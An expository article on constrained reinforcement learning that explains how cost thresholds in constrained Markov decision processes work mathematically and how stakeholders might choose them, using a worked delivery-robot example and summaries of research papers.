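# Setting constraint thresholds in constrained reinforcement learning from stakeholder preferences

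## What a threshold does in a constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, changing its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second measurement, the cost, and sets an upper limit on it, called the threshold. A delivery robot may earn reward for quick deliveries while its operator limits the rate of collisions, and a chatbot may earn reward for helpful answers while its developer limits the share of harmful ones. Most technical work starts from a threshold that somebody has already chosen. For example, *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety of a robot as keeping risks "within stated limits", which assumes that someone has stated them. How that person should choose the limits is a separate problem.

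### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step the system is in some state s (the robot is at a crossing, the pavement ahead is crowded) and takes an action a (wait, go slowly, go at full speed). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state, and randomised otherwise. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a reward to each step, and J_R(π) is the average total reward under policy π. Many papers discount later steps, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ a little below 1, and others use the long-run average reward per step.

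A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a), which says how much of the limited quantity each state and action incurs, and a threshold d, the largest expected cost allowed. J_C(π) is the expected cost, worked out in the same way as J_R(π). The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

If there are several costs, each has its own condition and threshold. Some papers instead write the conditions as extra rewards that must reach at least some level, which can be converted to this form by flipping the signs. A threshold is feasible if at least one policy can meet it. It is binding if the best policy meets it exactly, so that moving the threshold changes the policy.

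The model has roots in computer and communications engineering. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had message traffic and computer jobs in mind, and one limit they thought useful was on how often a system crashes. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which the tutorial blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calls a classic, gathered the theory. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. A network engineer can sometimes take a limit on delay from a service contract, but no contract specifies how often a robot may bump into people.

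J_C is an average, so a threshold d on it limits the average cost, not the cost of each run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint soft when d is above the lowest cost that any run can have. Some runs may then exceed d if others fall far enough below it to keep the average within the limit. For example, a limit of 5 incidents per 100 trips allows a week with nine incidents if other weeks have few enough to offset it.

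### A delivery robot with three policies

Suppose a delivery robot has only three deterministic policies. Under policy A it drives fast everywhere, under B it slows down near people, and under C it drives very slowly and takes a longer route.

| Policy | Reward per trip | Incidents per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

Let the threshold be d = 5 incidents per 100 trips. Policy A exceeds it. Policy B meets it with 4 incidents and earns a reward of 8 per trip, while C also meets it but earns much less. The operator can do better than B alone by mixing in A until the incident rate reaches the threshold. If the robot uses A on a share p of its trips and B on the rest, it causes 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p incidents per 100 trips, which reaches 5 at p = 1/6. This mix earns 10/6 + 8 × 5/6 = 8.33 per trip. Mixing A with C also reaches 5 incidents, with A on four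 trips in nine, but earns only 6.11.

This robot cannot meet a threshold below 1 on these streets, however long it trains. C causes one incident per 100 trips, and every mix of the three policies causes at least as many. A threshold of 10 or more has no effect because A already meets it, so only values of d between 1 and 10 are worth debating.

For a single cost, solving an ordinary MDP gives the lower end of that range. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that it is enough to ignore the reward, train for the lowest possible cost, and compare the result with d.

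### Occupancy measures and randomised policies

Real systems have far more than three policies, and searching through them directly is awkward. A choice early in a run changes which states come later, so the probabilities in a policy multiply together along the run, and neither J_R nor J_C is a simple function of them. The standard way round this is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the share of (discounted) time that it spends in state s taking action a. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) cites Borkar's work of 1988 for the idea. Once ρ is known, expected cost is just a weighted sum: take the cost of each state and action, multiply by how often the policy goes there, and add up. The same holds for reward. (With discounting, both sums need a constant factor 1/(1 − γ).)

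Not every table of shares is possible. The robot can't spend half its time at a crossing that it almost never reaches. The time spent in each state has to match the time flowing into it, either from the start of a run or from other states:

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. These flow equations, with the requirement that no share is negative, are exactly what a valid occupancy measure must satisfy, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes. And they are linear in ρ, like the reward and the cost. The whole CMDP therefore becomes a linear programme: maximise one weighted sum while other weighted sums stay within limits. Solvers handle such problems well. The solution gives the policy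 back by division, since the probability of action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the total time in s.

The geometry also explains the coin toss. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) describes the set of valid occupancy measures as a many-sided solid whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear programme always has a best solution at a corner, so an MDP without constraints never needs randomisation. A threshold cuts through the solid and creates new corners along the cut. Each new corner generally lies on an edge between two old ones, so it is a mix of two deterministic policies. For the robot, the solid is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and the cut at d = 5 crosses the edge between A and B one sixth of the way from B to A.

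Beutler and Ross proved the general version for one constraint on average cost. Under their assumptions, the best policy is either a single deterministic policy or a biased coin toss between two. With K constraints, a mix of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough, and Denardo and colleagues show that these can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages, randomising in more than K states is never necessary. Beutler and Ross toss their coin at every step, while the robot's operator tosses one before each trip. Both schemes can produce the same occupancy measure, and hence the same reward and cost, but the coins generally need different biases.

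*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that in many applications it is too hard to get people to accept randomisation, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. Under the mix at d = 5, a pedestrian who meets the robot on an A trip faces two and a half times the risk of one who meets it on a B trip, purely by chance. However, ruling out randomisation reduces the reward, by an amount that can change sharply with the threshold. At d = 5 the operator would fall back on B and lose 0.33. At d = 3.9 the only deterministic policy left is C, with a reward of 3, although a mix of B and C would earn 7.83. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation harder. The same post proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of thresholds is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in all large cases.

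In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best from every starting state. With a constraint, the best policy depends on how often each start occurs, as in the blog post's two-state example. Moving from the left state to the right earns 1 point of reward and adds 1 point of cost, being in the right state earns 1 point of reward and reduces cost by 1, and staying left changes neither. Only the first step counts, and d = 0. If half the runs start on the left, the policy can always move right, since the cost reductions from the other half offset the cost of moving. If three quarters start there, the best policy stays put with probability 2/3. If every run starts on the left, it can never move. The threshold stakeholders agree on is therefore tied to a particular mix of circumstances. If the robot is sent to a busier district, the same d will require different driving.

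### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Nobody can write out the linear programme for a neural network that controls a robot from camera images. The usual route there folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

This is the Lagrangian, and the Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on the cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one that does best on the combined reward r(s, a) − λ c(s, a). We can search for it with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For the robot, J_R − λJ_C is as follows.

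| Policy | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 6.67 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 7.2 | 6.67 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |

A light weight favours A, a middling one B and a heavy one C. Primal-dual training finds the weight by itself. It improves the policy at the current multiplier, measures the cost, and then updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. When the cost exceeds the threshold, λ rises and the next round of training takes the cost more seriously. When there is room to spare, λ falls, and the max stops it at zero.

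With η = 0.01, d = 5 and λ starting at 0, policy A is best at first. Its cost is 5 above the threshold, so λ rises by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.35. Policy B is then best, and its cost is 1 below the threshold, so λ falls by 0.01 a round to 0.33, where A is best again. One round of A raises λ to 0.38, five rounds of B bring it back to 0.33, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The multiplier oscillates around 1/3, and the robot uses A one round in six, which is the right mix.

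No single round in that loop has the right policy, though. At λ = 1/3, policies A and B tie, as does every mix of them, including the mixes that break the threshold, so even a perfectly chosen weight doesn't determine which to use. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base and two outposts. From the base it must go to one of the outposts, and from an outpost it may stay or return. It should spend as much time as possible at the base while spending at least a third of its time at each outpost. The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere. But a deterministic policy always leaves the base for the same outpost and never visits the other, and any fixed weighting of the three regions has a deterministic policy among its best, so no weighting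 can guarantee the random policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead prove a result about the loop as a whole. Given accurate measurements and some policy that meets the thresholds with room to spare, the actions the loop produces meet the thresholds in the long run with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the best by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far the cost of a single step can lie from its threshold. Their remedy is to give the policy λ as an extra input and to keep updating λ after training ends.

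For any λ, the largest value of L is an upper bound on the best reward under the constraint, because the extra term never lowers L for a policy that meets the threshold. For the robot at d = 5, the bound is 10 at λ = 0, 8.33 at λ = 1/3 and 9 at λ = 1. The method relies on strong duality, which means that the lowest bound over all λ equals the best constrained reward, as it does here. Searching over weights therefore loses no reward compared with solving the constrained problem directly.

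Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this for the discounted problem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The result is not obvious, because the problem looks complicated when written in terms of policies. Their key step is to mix the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different thresholds. The mixture meets a weighted average of the two thresholds and earns the same weighted average of the two rewards. For example, B earns 8 at d = 4 and A earns 10 at d = 10, so an even mix earns 9 at d = 7. They also argue that using a neural network that can closely imitate any policy loses almost nothing. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also uses occupancy measures to establish strong duality for a broad class of problems with long-run averages.

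Paternain and colleagues assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy meet every threshold with room to spare. For the robot, that means d above 1. At d = 1 exactly, only C qualifies, and it has no room to spare. Duality still holds there, because, as *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) points out, the duality of linear programmes does not depend on the Slater condition. But every multiplier from 5/3 upwards gives the same bound, so the set of correct multipliers has no upper limit. Below 1, J_C − d is positive for every policy, so the update pushes λ up without limit. A little slack keeps the multipliers finite and the training stable, which is a technical reason to be wary of stakeholders' thresholds that can only just be met.

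Strong duality can fail when the designer doesn't know how the environment behaves and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval. The tightest upper bound on reward from the weights is strictly above the best achievable reward unless the interval is a single point.

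### Cost function, threshold and weight

People who disagree about how careful the robot should be may be disagreeing about the cost function, the threshold, or the weight. If the cost function counts a near miss as an incident, B might go from 4 incidents to 9 while C stays at 1, and the same limit of 5 that used to permit B now forbids it. If a pedestrians' group asks for a threshold of d = 2, the operator gets a reward of 4.67, while the operator's own preference for d = 8 would yield 9.33. Since the weight λ applies to incidents per 100 trips, λ = 1/3 amounts to subtracting 33 points of reward for each incident, and somebody may well think that an injured ankle deserves a larger penalty.

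Paternain and colleagues show that varying the threshold and varying the weight trace out the same set of best compromises, but thresholds and weights do not correspond one to one. Every weight between 1/3 and 5/3 leads to policy B, so two people who would penalize an incident by 40 and 160 points want the same driving. Every threshold between 4 and 10 corresponds to the single weight of 1/3, so a penalty of 33 points does not specify where in that range the robot should be.

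Fixed weights and fixed thresholds also respond differently when rewards change. Suppose that fast delivery becomes more valuable and A now earns 13 per trip. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the best policy changes from B to A, and incidents rise from 4 to 10 per 100 trips. With a fixed threshold of 5, incidents stay at 5 and only the reward changes, to 8.83. A weight therefore suits stakeholders who think enough benefit can justify harm, while a threshold suits those who think pedestrians should not bear more risk because parcels have become more profitable.

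Weights also appear harder to get right in practice. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. These requirements took one line to write down, but the penalty weights had to be found by search, with seven values tried for each. All seven weights satisfied the marker requirement on its own. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and still did the task well, and with all three, none of 343 did. This was one task and a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search would help.

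Setting thresholds also involves guesswork. Roy and colleagues mention earlier experiments with simulated robots in which the researchers had to train without any constraint first, to learn the normal range of costs, before they could choose sensible limits. Roy and colleagues consider this a design difficulty. That is fair for a benchmark, where any limit that makes the problem interesting will do, but a limit on injuries has to be acceptable to someone.

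### Where the number comes from

The training loop can't supply d, because its update compares the measured cost with d and adjusts only λ. Adding a step that adjusts d wouldn't help, because an algorithm that chose d to maximize reward would choose 10 or more, and one that chose it to minimize incidents would choose 1. Choosing a value in between requires a value judgement about how many incidents are tolerable for how many deliveries. Measurements can inform that judgement by showing that raising d from 4 to 5 gains a third of a point per trip (economists would call this the shadow price), but they don't show whether that gain is worth one more person knocked over in every hundred trips.

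The stakeholders, whose judgement counts, are the people the system affects and those who answer for it. For the robot, they might include the firm that runs it, its customers, the people who share the pavement with it, the insurer, and the city that grants the permit. Even people on the same pavement may see an incident differently, as a blind pedestrian or wheelchair user might from a jogger. Some stakeholders gain from the deliveries and bear none of the risk, and for others it is the reverse, so they are unlikely to all name the same threshold.

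Getting a usable d from such people takes several steps, which depend on one another in a rough order. The first is to choose what to count and in what unit, because a threshold on a badly chosen quantity protects nobody. The second is to find the best reward attainable at each threshold, since people can hardly judge a limit without knowing how much reward it gives up. The third is to ask stakeholders for an acceptable level or, where they find numbers hard to give, to infer one from their verdicts on particular runs. Their answers will conflict and need combining. Training must then deal with a threshold that may be tight, impossible to meet or due for revision. Both the threshold and the measured cost also carry errors that call for a margin. All of these steps are harder for language models, whose costs are themselves the output of a learned judge.

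## Choosing the quantity to be limited and its unit

Some cost functions add up things that people would not normally count together. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) used a driving simulator in which a car incurs cost for leaving the road, speeding and coming too close to other vehicles, and they set the threshold at 0.1. A motorist could not say whether 0.1 is acceptable, because it might permit regular tailgating or occasionally leaving the road, depending on how the programmer scaled the three terms.

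Discounting makes such a number even harder to interpret. If an event occurs on 1% of the steps of a very long run, the discounted sum of its costs is 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.99. A threshold of 0.1 on the sum therefore allows ten times as many events when γ = 0.9 as when γ = 0.99. Engineers choose γ to suit training, and a pedestrians' group has no reason to know its value.

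### Costs that count a named behaviour

Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only indicator cost functions. The designer names a behaviour, such as standing on forbidden ground, and sets c(s, a) = 1 if the behaviour occurs in state s with action a, and 0 otherwise, so the threshold becomes a rate.

Let a run have steps 0 to T, and let Z = Σ_t γ^t be the sum of all the discount weights. The expected value of something that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

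J_C(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] = Σ_t γ^t Pr(the behaviour occurs at step t).

Dividing by Z gives

J_C(π)/Z = Σ_t (γ^t/Z) Pr(the behaviour occurs at step t).

The weights γ^t/Z are positive and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the unwanted behavior occurs at a randomly drawn step, with early steps more likely to be drawn. The condition J_C ≤ d is the same as J_C/Z ≤ d/Z, so the designer can choose the rate d/Z directly and let the software convert it to d.

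The extra weight on early steps is still awkward to explain. In a run of four steps with γ = 0.9, and so Z = 3.439, one step on forbidden ground gives a rate of 0.29 if it comes first and 0.21 if it comes last, although an observer would count one step in four. In practice, Roy and colleagues check a threshold against the unweighted average over a batch of recent steps, which gives 0.25 in both cases.

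Indicators also make it easy to turn a requirement round. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a cost of 1 for every step spent looking elsewhere, with a threshold of 0.10. And because the scale always runs from 0 to 1, the designer no longer has to train an unconstrained agent just to learn what a typical cost looks like. (Whether any good policy can reach a rate of 1% is another matter, and the scale gives no hint of it.)

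Ubisoft, where two of the researchers did this work as interns, explains the appeal of setting a limit with the example of a game character that jumps too much. A designer has no obvious way to decide how large a penalty each jump deserves, but a 10% limit on jumping is easier to picture, since it lets the character jump when it needs to and stops it from jumping constantly.

### How well the constrained method worked

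Roy and colleagues searched 343 combinations of weights without success, using about a billion simulation steps at 3 million per run. The weights ranged from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale. In the search with two requirements, only 2 of 49 pairs succeeded, and both combined a small weight on looking at the marker (0.10 or 0.25) with a much larger one on avoiding lava, the forbidden ground (2.0 or 1.0). Avoiding lava interfered with the task far more than looking at the marker did.

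The team then trained agents with thresholds on up to five behaviours in the same small arena. The limits were 10% of steps for looking away from the marker, 40% for being off the ground, and 1% each for lava, speeding and low energy. Agents given one limit at a time met it and learned to reach their goal, but agents given all five met the limits and failed the task completely. They had settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no limits, and they could not reach a better policy without first passing through policies that broke one.

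The remedy was a sixth constraint, which allowed the agent to miss its goal in at most 1% of episodes. Agents trained with it met all the limits and did the task, and they learned faster when the multiplier on this constraint could also raise the weight on the main reward. The method also worked on a much larger map with four behavioural limits, where training took up to 50 million steps.

This is decent evidence that training can meet several specified rates without a search over weights. The experiments didn't test whether designers find rates easier to choose than weights, though that seems likely. A drawback of the sixth constraint is that stakeholders may have to agree on a minimum level of service as well as on limits for the harms.

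### Rare events, severity and what counts as one

Training estimates each rate from a batch of steps, and a rare behaviour may not occur in a given batch. On the large map, the limit on lava was 0.1% of steps and each batch held 5,000 steps, so an agent exactly at the limit would touch lava about five times per batch. A limit on serious injuries should probably be one step in a million or lower. With a limit of one in a million, an agent exactly at the limit would cause no injuries in 99.5% of batches, and the multiplier would drift down during those batches. A batch with a single injury would then give an estimated rate 200 times the limit.

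Developers often respond by limiting a more common event that tends to precede the rare one. Tomashevskiy did this for simulated cars in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), basing the cost on closeness to other vehicles because short simulations contain few collisions. He tested a filter that replaces risky actions before the car takes them. On a merging task, the filter cut the collision rate from 0.112 to 0.012 and nearly eliminated proximity risk as he measured it. But the average minimum distance to other vehicles also fell, from 25.4 to 19.8. A stakeholder who had asked for an equally reasonable-sounding limit on minimum distance would have concluded that the filter made the cars more dangerous, so developers need to check a substitute measure against the harm it stands for.

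An indicator also counts a brushed sleeve and a broken leg as one incident each. The operator of the delivery robot could use two indicators, with a limit of 4 per 100 trips on light contact and a far lower limit on injuries. Or it could use a graded cost in which an injury counts as, say, 50 light contacts. The graded cost needs only one threshold, but somebody has to justify the 50, and thresholds were supposed to make such exchange rates unnecessary. I think separate limits are usually the better choice while there are only a few kinds of harm, though Roy and colleagues' trouble with five limits shows that the number of limits can't grow indefinitely.

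A limit on events also depends on when an event begins and ends. Ubisoft acknowledges that the method assumes software can detect the behaviour. Even with perfect detection, "10% jumping" could mean that the character starts a jump on 10% of steps or that it spends 10% of its time in the air. These differ because a single jump lasts many steps. Similarly, if a robot pushes against someone for three seconds, the person would count one incident, but a program that checks ten times a second might count thirty.

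The denominator matters too. If an incident takes up one step and a trip takes 600, policy B's 4 incidents per 100 trips amount to 0.0067% of steps. A robot could halve that figure by spending another 600 steps per trip in an empty side street, without preventing any incidents. These extra steps would not change a rate per trip.

### Averages, chances and tails

All of these limits apply to an average, so they allow the short bursts of unsafe behaviour that Tomashevskiy warns of. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect such bursts in navigation. A robot that has just hit something is likely to be in a bad position, so one collision leads to others and a few runs account for most of the cost.

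Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips a week and the stakeholders are considering three limits: an average of at most 5 incidents a week, more than 10 incidents in at most 5% of weeks, and an average of at most 15 incidents a week over the worst 10% of weeks. Four patterns of incidents compare as follows.

| Incidents | Average per week | Weeks with over 10 | Average of worst 10% of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
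| 4 every week | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 22 in one week in 10, otherwise 2 | 4 | 10% | 22 |
| 52 in one week in 25, otherwise 2 | 4 | 4% | 22 |
| 6 every week | 6 | 0% | 6 |
| *Limit* | *5* | *5%* | *15* |

The robot with occasional weeks of 22 incidents meets the limit on the average but exceeds the limits on the share of bad weeks and the tail average. The robot with rare weeks of 52 incidents meets the limits on the average and on the share of bad weeks, because that share doesn't reflect how bad the weeks are. It exceeds only the limit on the tail average. The robot with six incidents every week exceeds only the limit on the average. No single limit can therefore replace the other two.

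A limit on the share of weeks with more than 10 incidents is a chance constraint, Pr(N > 10) ≤ 0.05, where N is the number of incidents in a week. It fits the standard framework if the state includes the week's running count and the cost function equals 1 when that count first exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise. The expected cost per week is then Pr(N > 10).

The tail average has the name conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a tail of size β,

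CVaR_β(N) = min over t of { t + E[max(N − t, 0)]/β }.

Here t is a trial cut-off, and the best t is at the edge of the worst share β of outcomes. For the robot with rare weeks of 52 incidents and β = 0.1, the best cut-off is t = 2, which gives a tail average of 2 + (0.04 × 50)/0.1 = 22. The rare weeks fill only 4 of the worst 10 percentage points, and ordinary weeks fill the rest. With β = 0.04, the tail average is 52. Stakeholders who want a tail limit must therefore agree on the size of the tail as well as the threshold.

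They must also decide whether the tail refers to single steps or whole runs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to single steps, weighted by how often the policy reaches them, whereas many earlier papers apply it to the total of a whole run. If a robot brushes against ten people in one trip, the total is very bad even though no single step is. If it hits one person at full speed, that step is very bad, but the trip's total may be ordinary.

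For a fixed cut-off and multiplier, the step version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an altered reward. Lee and colleagues can therefore train the policy with any standard algorithm, adjust λ and t, and repeat. In tests on four simulated navigation tasks, the trained agents had no violations over their last ten evaluation episodes, while an unconstrained agent incurred costs between 38 and 207. Reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58 on the Button task, in which a robot must press the right button among obstacles, and from 21.89 to 13.56 on Goal, in which it must reach a target. Reward rose from 0.93 to 2.42 on Push, in which the robot must move a box.

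These figures are limited evidence about tails, because ten episodes can't show how often something rare happens, and the comparison with an unconstrained agent doesn't separate the effect of the tail measure from the effect of having any limit. The costs on these tasks were also indicators, equal to 1 on steps where the behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise. If a behaviour occurs on a share p of steps, its CVaR over steps is p/β when p is below β, and 1 otherwise. Requiring this CVaR to be at most some c < 1 is the same as requiring p ≤ cβ, which is just a stricter limit on the ordinary rate. A tail average adds information only if the cost has degrees of severity or if the average is taken over totals for runs or weeks.

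An insurer who pays a similar sum for every incident will probably care about the average. A chance constraint suits a city that suspends the permit after any week with more than 10 incidents. The tail average suits people who fear a disastrous week, but it is the hardest of the three to explain, and the worst tenth of a full year of operation is only about five weeks of data.

### The same number on different tasks

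A threshold set for one task doesn't transfer to another, even when the cost is a well-defined count. Li and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. The cost is the number of steps above a speed limit in the three running tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid), and the number of collisions in Goal, Push and Button. They normally give each task its own threshold, but for this test they set all six to 20. These are the returns (total rewards) of a standard constrained learner that could see the true costs.

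| Task | Usual threshold | Return at usual threshold | Return at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2619 | 2803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3057 | 3075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5876 | 6248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

On Push and Button, returns collapsed for all four methods, including three that had to infer the constraint from judgements of behaviour. Li and colleagues say returns fell to near zero, which slightly overstates the drop for the learner in the table. It kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. One of the other methods had earned only 1.07 and −2.01 at the looser limits, so it had little return to lose. On the running tasks, the learner used up the extra allowance. On Walker2d, its speeding steps rose from about 5 to about 20 per episode, while its return rose by less than 1%, well within the variation between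 training runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that thresholds should scale with difficulty, since a uniform limit is too loose to matter on easy tasks and too tight to meet on hard ones. This is sensible for comparing algorithms but would be an odd rule for deployment, because being hit by a robot is no less harmful when the task is difficult. A stakeholder could reasonably insist on a limit of 20 for every task and accept that nobody should use the robot for Button yet. The unit also obscures severity, because 20 speeding steps and 20 collisions give the same count despite very different amounts of harm.

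The choice of unit also matters when exposure varies from place to place. Suppose the delivery robot meets 10 people per trip in a quiet suburb and 50 in the centre of town. A limit of five incidents per 100 trips then allows one incident per 200 encounters in the suburb and one per 1,000 in the centre. If the operator instead applies the suburb's limit per encounter in the centre, it allows 25 incidents per 100 trips there. A pedestrian thinking about her own risk may prefer a limit per encounter, while a hospital that treats the injured will care about the total number of incidents. Both units are acceptable, but the stakeholders should know which one they have agreed to.

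### From a vague wish to a limit

People usually start with a general quality they want, such as consideration in a robot or diversity in recommendations, rather than a countable event. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Theocharous and colleagues ask whether "diversity" means 3 or 4 categories of item, and whether it applies to the last 5 recommendations or the last 10. If a film service shows five dramas, then three comedies, then two thrillers, it meets a requirement of at least three genres over the last 10 films but not over the last 5, which include only comedies and thrillers.

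Mu and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the diversity rule for a simulator fitted to 100,000 film ratings. Their rules forbid certain recommendations outright, but they can easily be converted into thresholds on an expected cost. The cost is 1 when the last ten recommendations contain fewer than three genres and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is the largest tolerable share of recommendations with a cost of 1, perhaps 5%. Someone must decide what counts as a genre, how far back to look, how many genres are enough, how often the service may fall short and whose recommendations to average. If the average covers all users, a service could meet the 5% limit while showing one user in twenty nothing but dramas. A limit on each user's own rate would prevent that.

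Mu and colleagues let an algorithm try all the versions instead of choosing one in advance. It favours the rules under which the system has earned the most reward, and drops a rule once learning under it has levelled off at a lower reward than another achieves, provided a less restrictive option remains. On the film task, an unrestricted learner needed about 1.5 times as many episodes to reach 90% of the best return. In a separate simulation of algebra teaching, where the rules set which problems a student must master before others, the tightest rule led to quick learning but a much lower final return, so trying several rules protected against a bad guess.

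This works when the rule is a means to the reward. If a film service wants diversity because viewers give varied recommendations higher ratings, then ratings are the right way to choose between 3 genres and 4. It doesn't suit a public broadcaster with a duty to show a range of programmes, because the algorithm would drop the diversity rule if viewers preferred more of the same. In Mu and colleagues' simulation of HIV treatment, every candidate rule lowered the reward, and the algorithm moved towards having no rule.

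## Working out what each threshold costs in performance

Once stakeholders have agreed on what to count, they need to know which limits a policy can meet and how much reward is lost under each one. Both follow from the trade-off curve V(d), the highest reward any policy can attain with J_C ≤ d.

### The feasible range

The curve starts at the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, write this as an average over starting states. Let V_C*(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, which ordinary training can estimate if it ignores the reward. A threshold is then feasible exactly when

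d ≥ E[V_C*(s₀)],

where s₀ is a random starting state. Suppose the delivery robot causes at least 0.5 incidents per 100 trips from a quiet depot and at least 1.5 from a busy one. If half its trips start at each, the lowest feasible threshold is 1. If the operator opens a second busy depot and splits the trips equally among the three, the minimum rises to 1.17, and a limit of 1 that the robot used to meet becomes impossible.

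The useful range ends at the cost of the best unconstrained policy, which is 10 incidents for the robot.

Limits that can each be met alone may be impossible to meet together. Suppose 5% of deliveries are late under policy A, 10% under B and 40% under C. The city wants at most 2 incidents per 100 trips, which C can meet, and customers want at most 20% of deliveries to be late, which A and B can meet. But the most punctual mix that meets the city's limit uses C on two-thirds of trips and B on the rest, so 30% of deliveries are late. To check a set of limits, the operator has to minimise one cost while keeping the others below their thresholds, which is itself a CMDP. Brahmanage and Kumar's extension to several costs compares each cost only with its own minimum. An operator using it would accept both the city's and the customers' limits and then discover that no policy satisfies both.

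### The shape of the curve

These are some points on the robot's curve.

| Threshold d | Best mix of policies | V(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C on every trip | 3 |
| 2 | C on 2/3 of trips, B on 1/3 | 4.67 |
| 4 | B on every trip | 8 |
| 5 | B on 5/6, A on 1/6 | 8.33 |
| 8 | B on 1/3, A on 2/3 | 9.33 |
| 10 or more | A on every trip | 10 |

V(d) never decreases, because a policy that meets a strict limit also meets any looser one. It is also concave, which means that each further unit of slack gains at most as much reward as the unit before. This follows from the mixing step in Paternain and colleagues' proof. A mix that uses the best policy for d₁ with probability p, and the best policy for d₂ otherwise, meets the averaged threshold and earns the averaged reward, so

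V(pd₁ + (1 − p)d₂) ≥ pV(d₁) + (1 − p)V(d₂).

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) note in *Threshold UCT* that the curve consists of finitely many straight pieces if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The corners therefore determine the whole curve. For the robot, three policies are enough, and mixing them gives every other point on the curve.

Without randomisation, the curve is a staircase. The robot earns 3 for any d from 1 to just under 4, 8 from 4 to just under 10, and 10 from 10 upward. Tightening the limit from 9.9 to 4 leaves the reward unchanged, but tightening it from 4 to 3.9 lowers the reward by 5 points per trip. An operator who won't randomise should show stakeholders the staircase, since the smooth curve includes rewards that the robot won't earn.

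### Why the slope equals the multiplier

For any weight λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the largest value of J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) over all policies. The largest value of the Lagrangian is then g(λ) + λd, which is an upper bound on the constrained reward for any λ, so

V(d) ≤ g(λ) + λd.

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that never falls below the curve. Strong duality means that for a given threshold d₀, the correct multiplier λ₀ gives a line that touches the curve there, so V(d₀) = g(λ₀) + λ₀d₀. Subtracting this from the inequality gives

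V(d) − V(d₀) ≤ λ₀(d − d₀).

Taking d slightly above d₀ shows that the slope to the right of d₀ is at most λ₀. Taking d slightly below d₀ shows that the slope to the left is at least λ₀, because dividing by the negative d − d₀ reverses the inequality. Where the curve is straight, the two slopes are equal, so λ₀ equals both. This common value is the shadow price, the reward gained by loosening the threshold by one unit.

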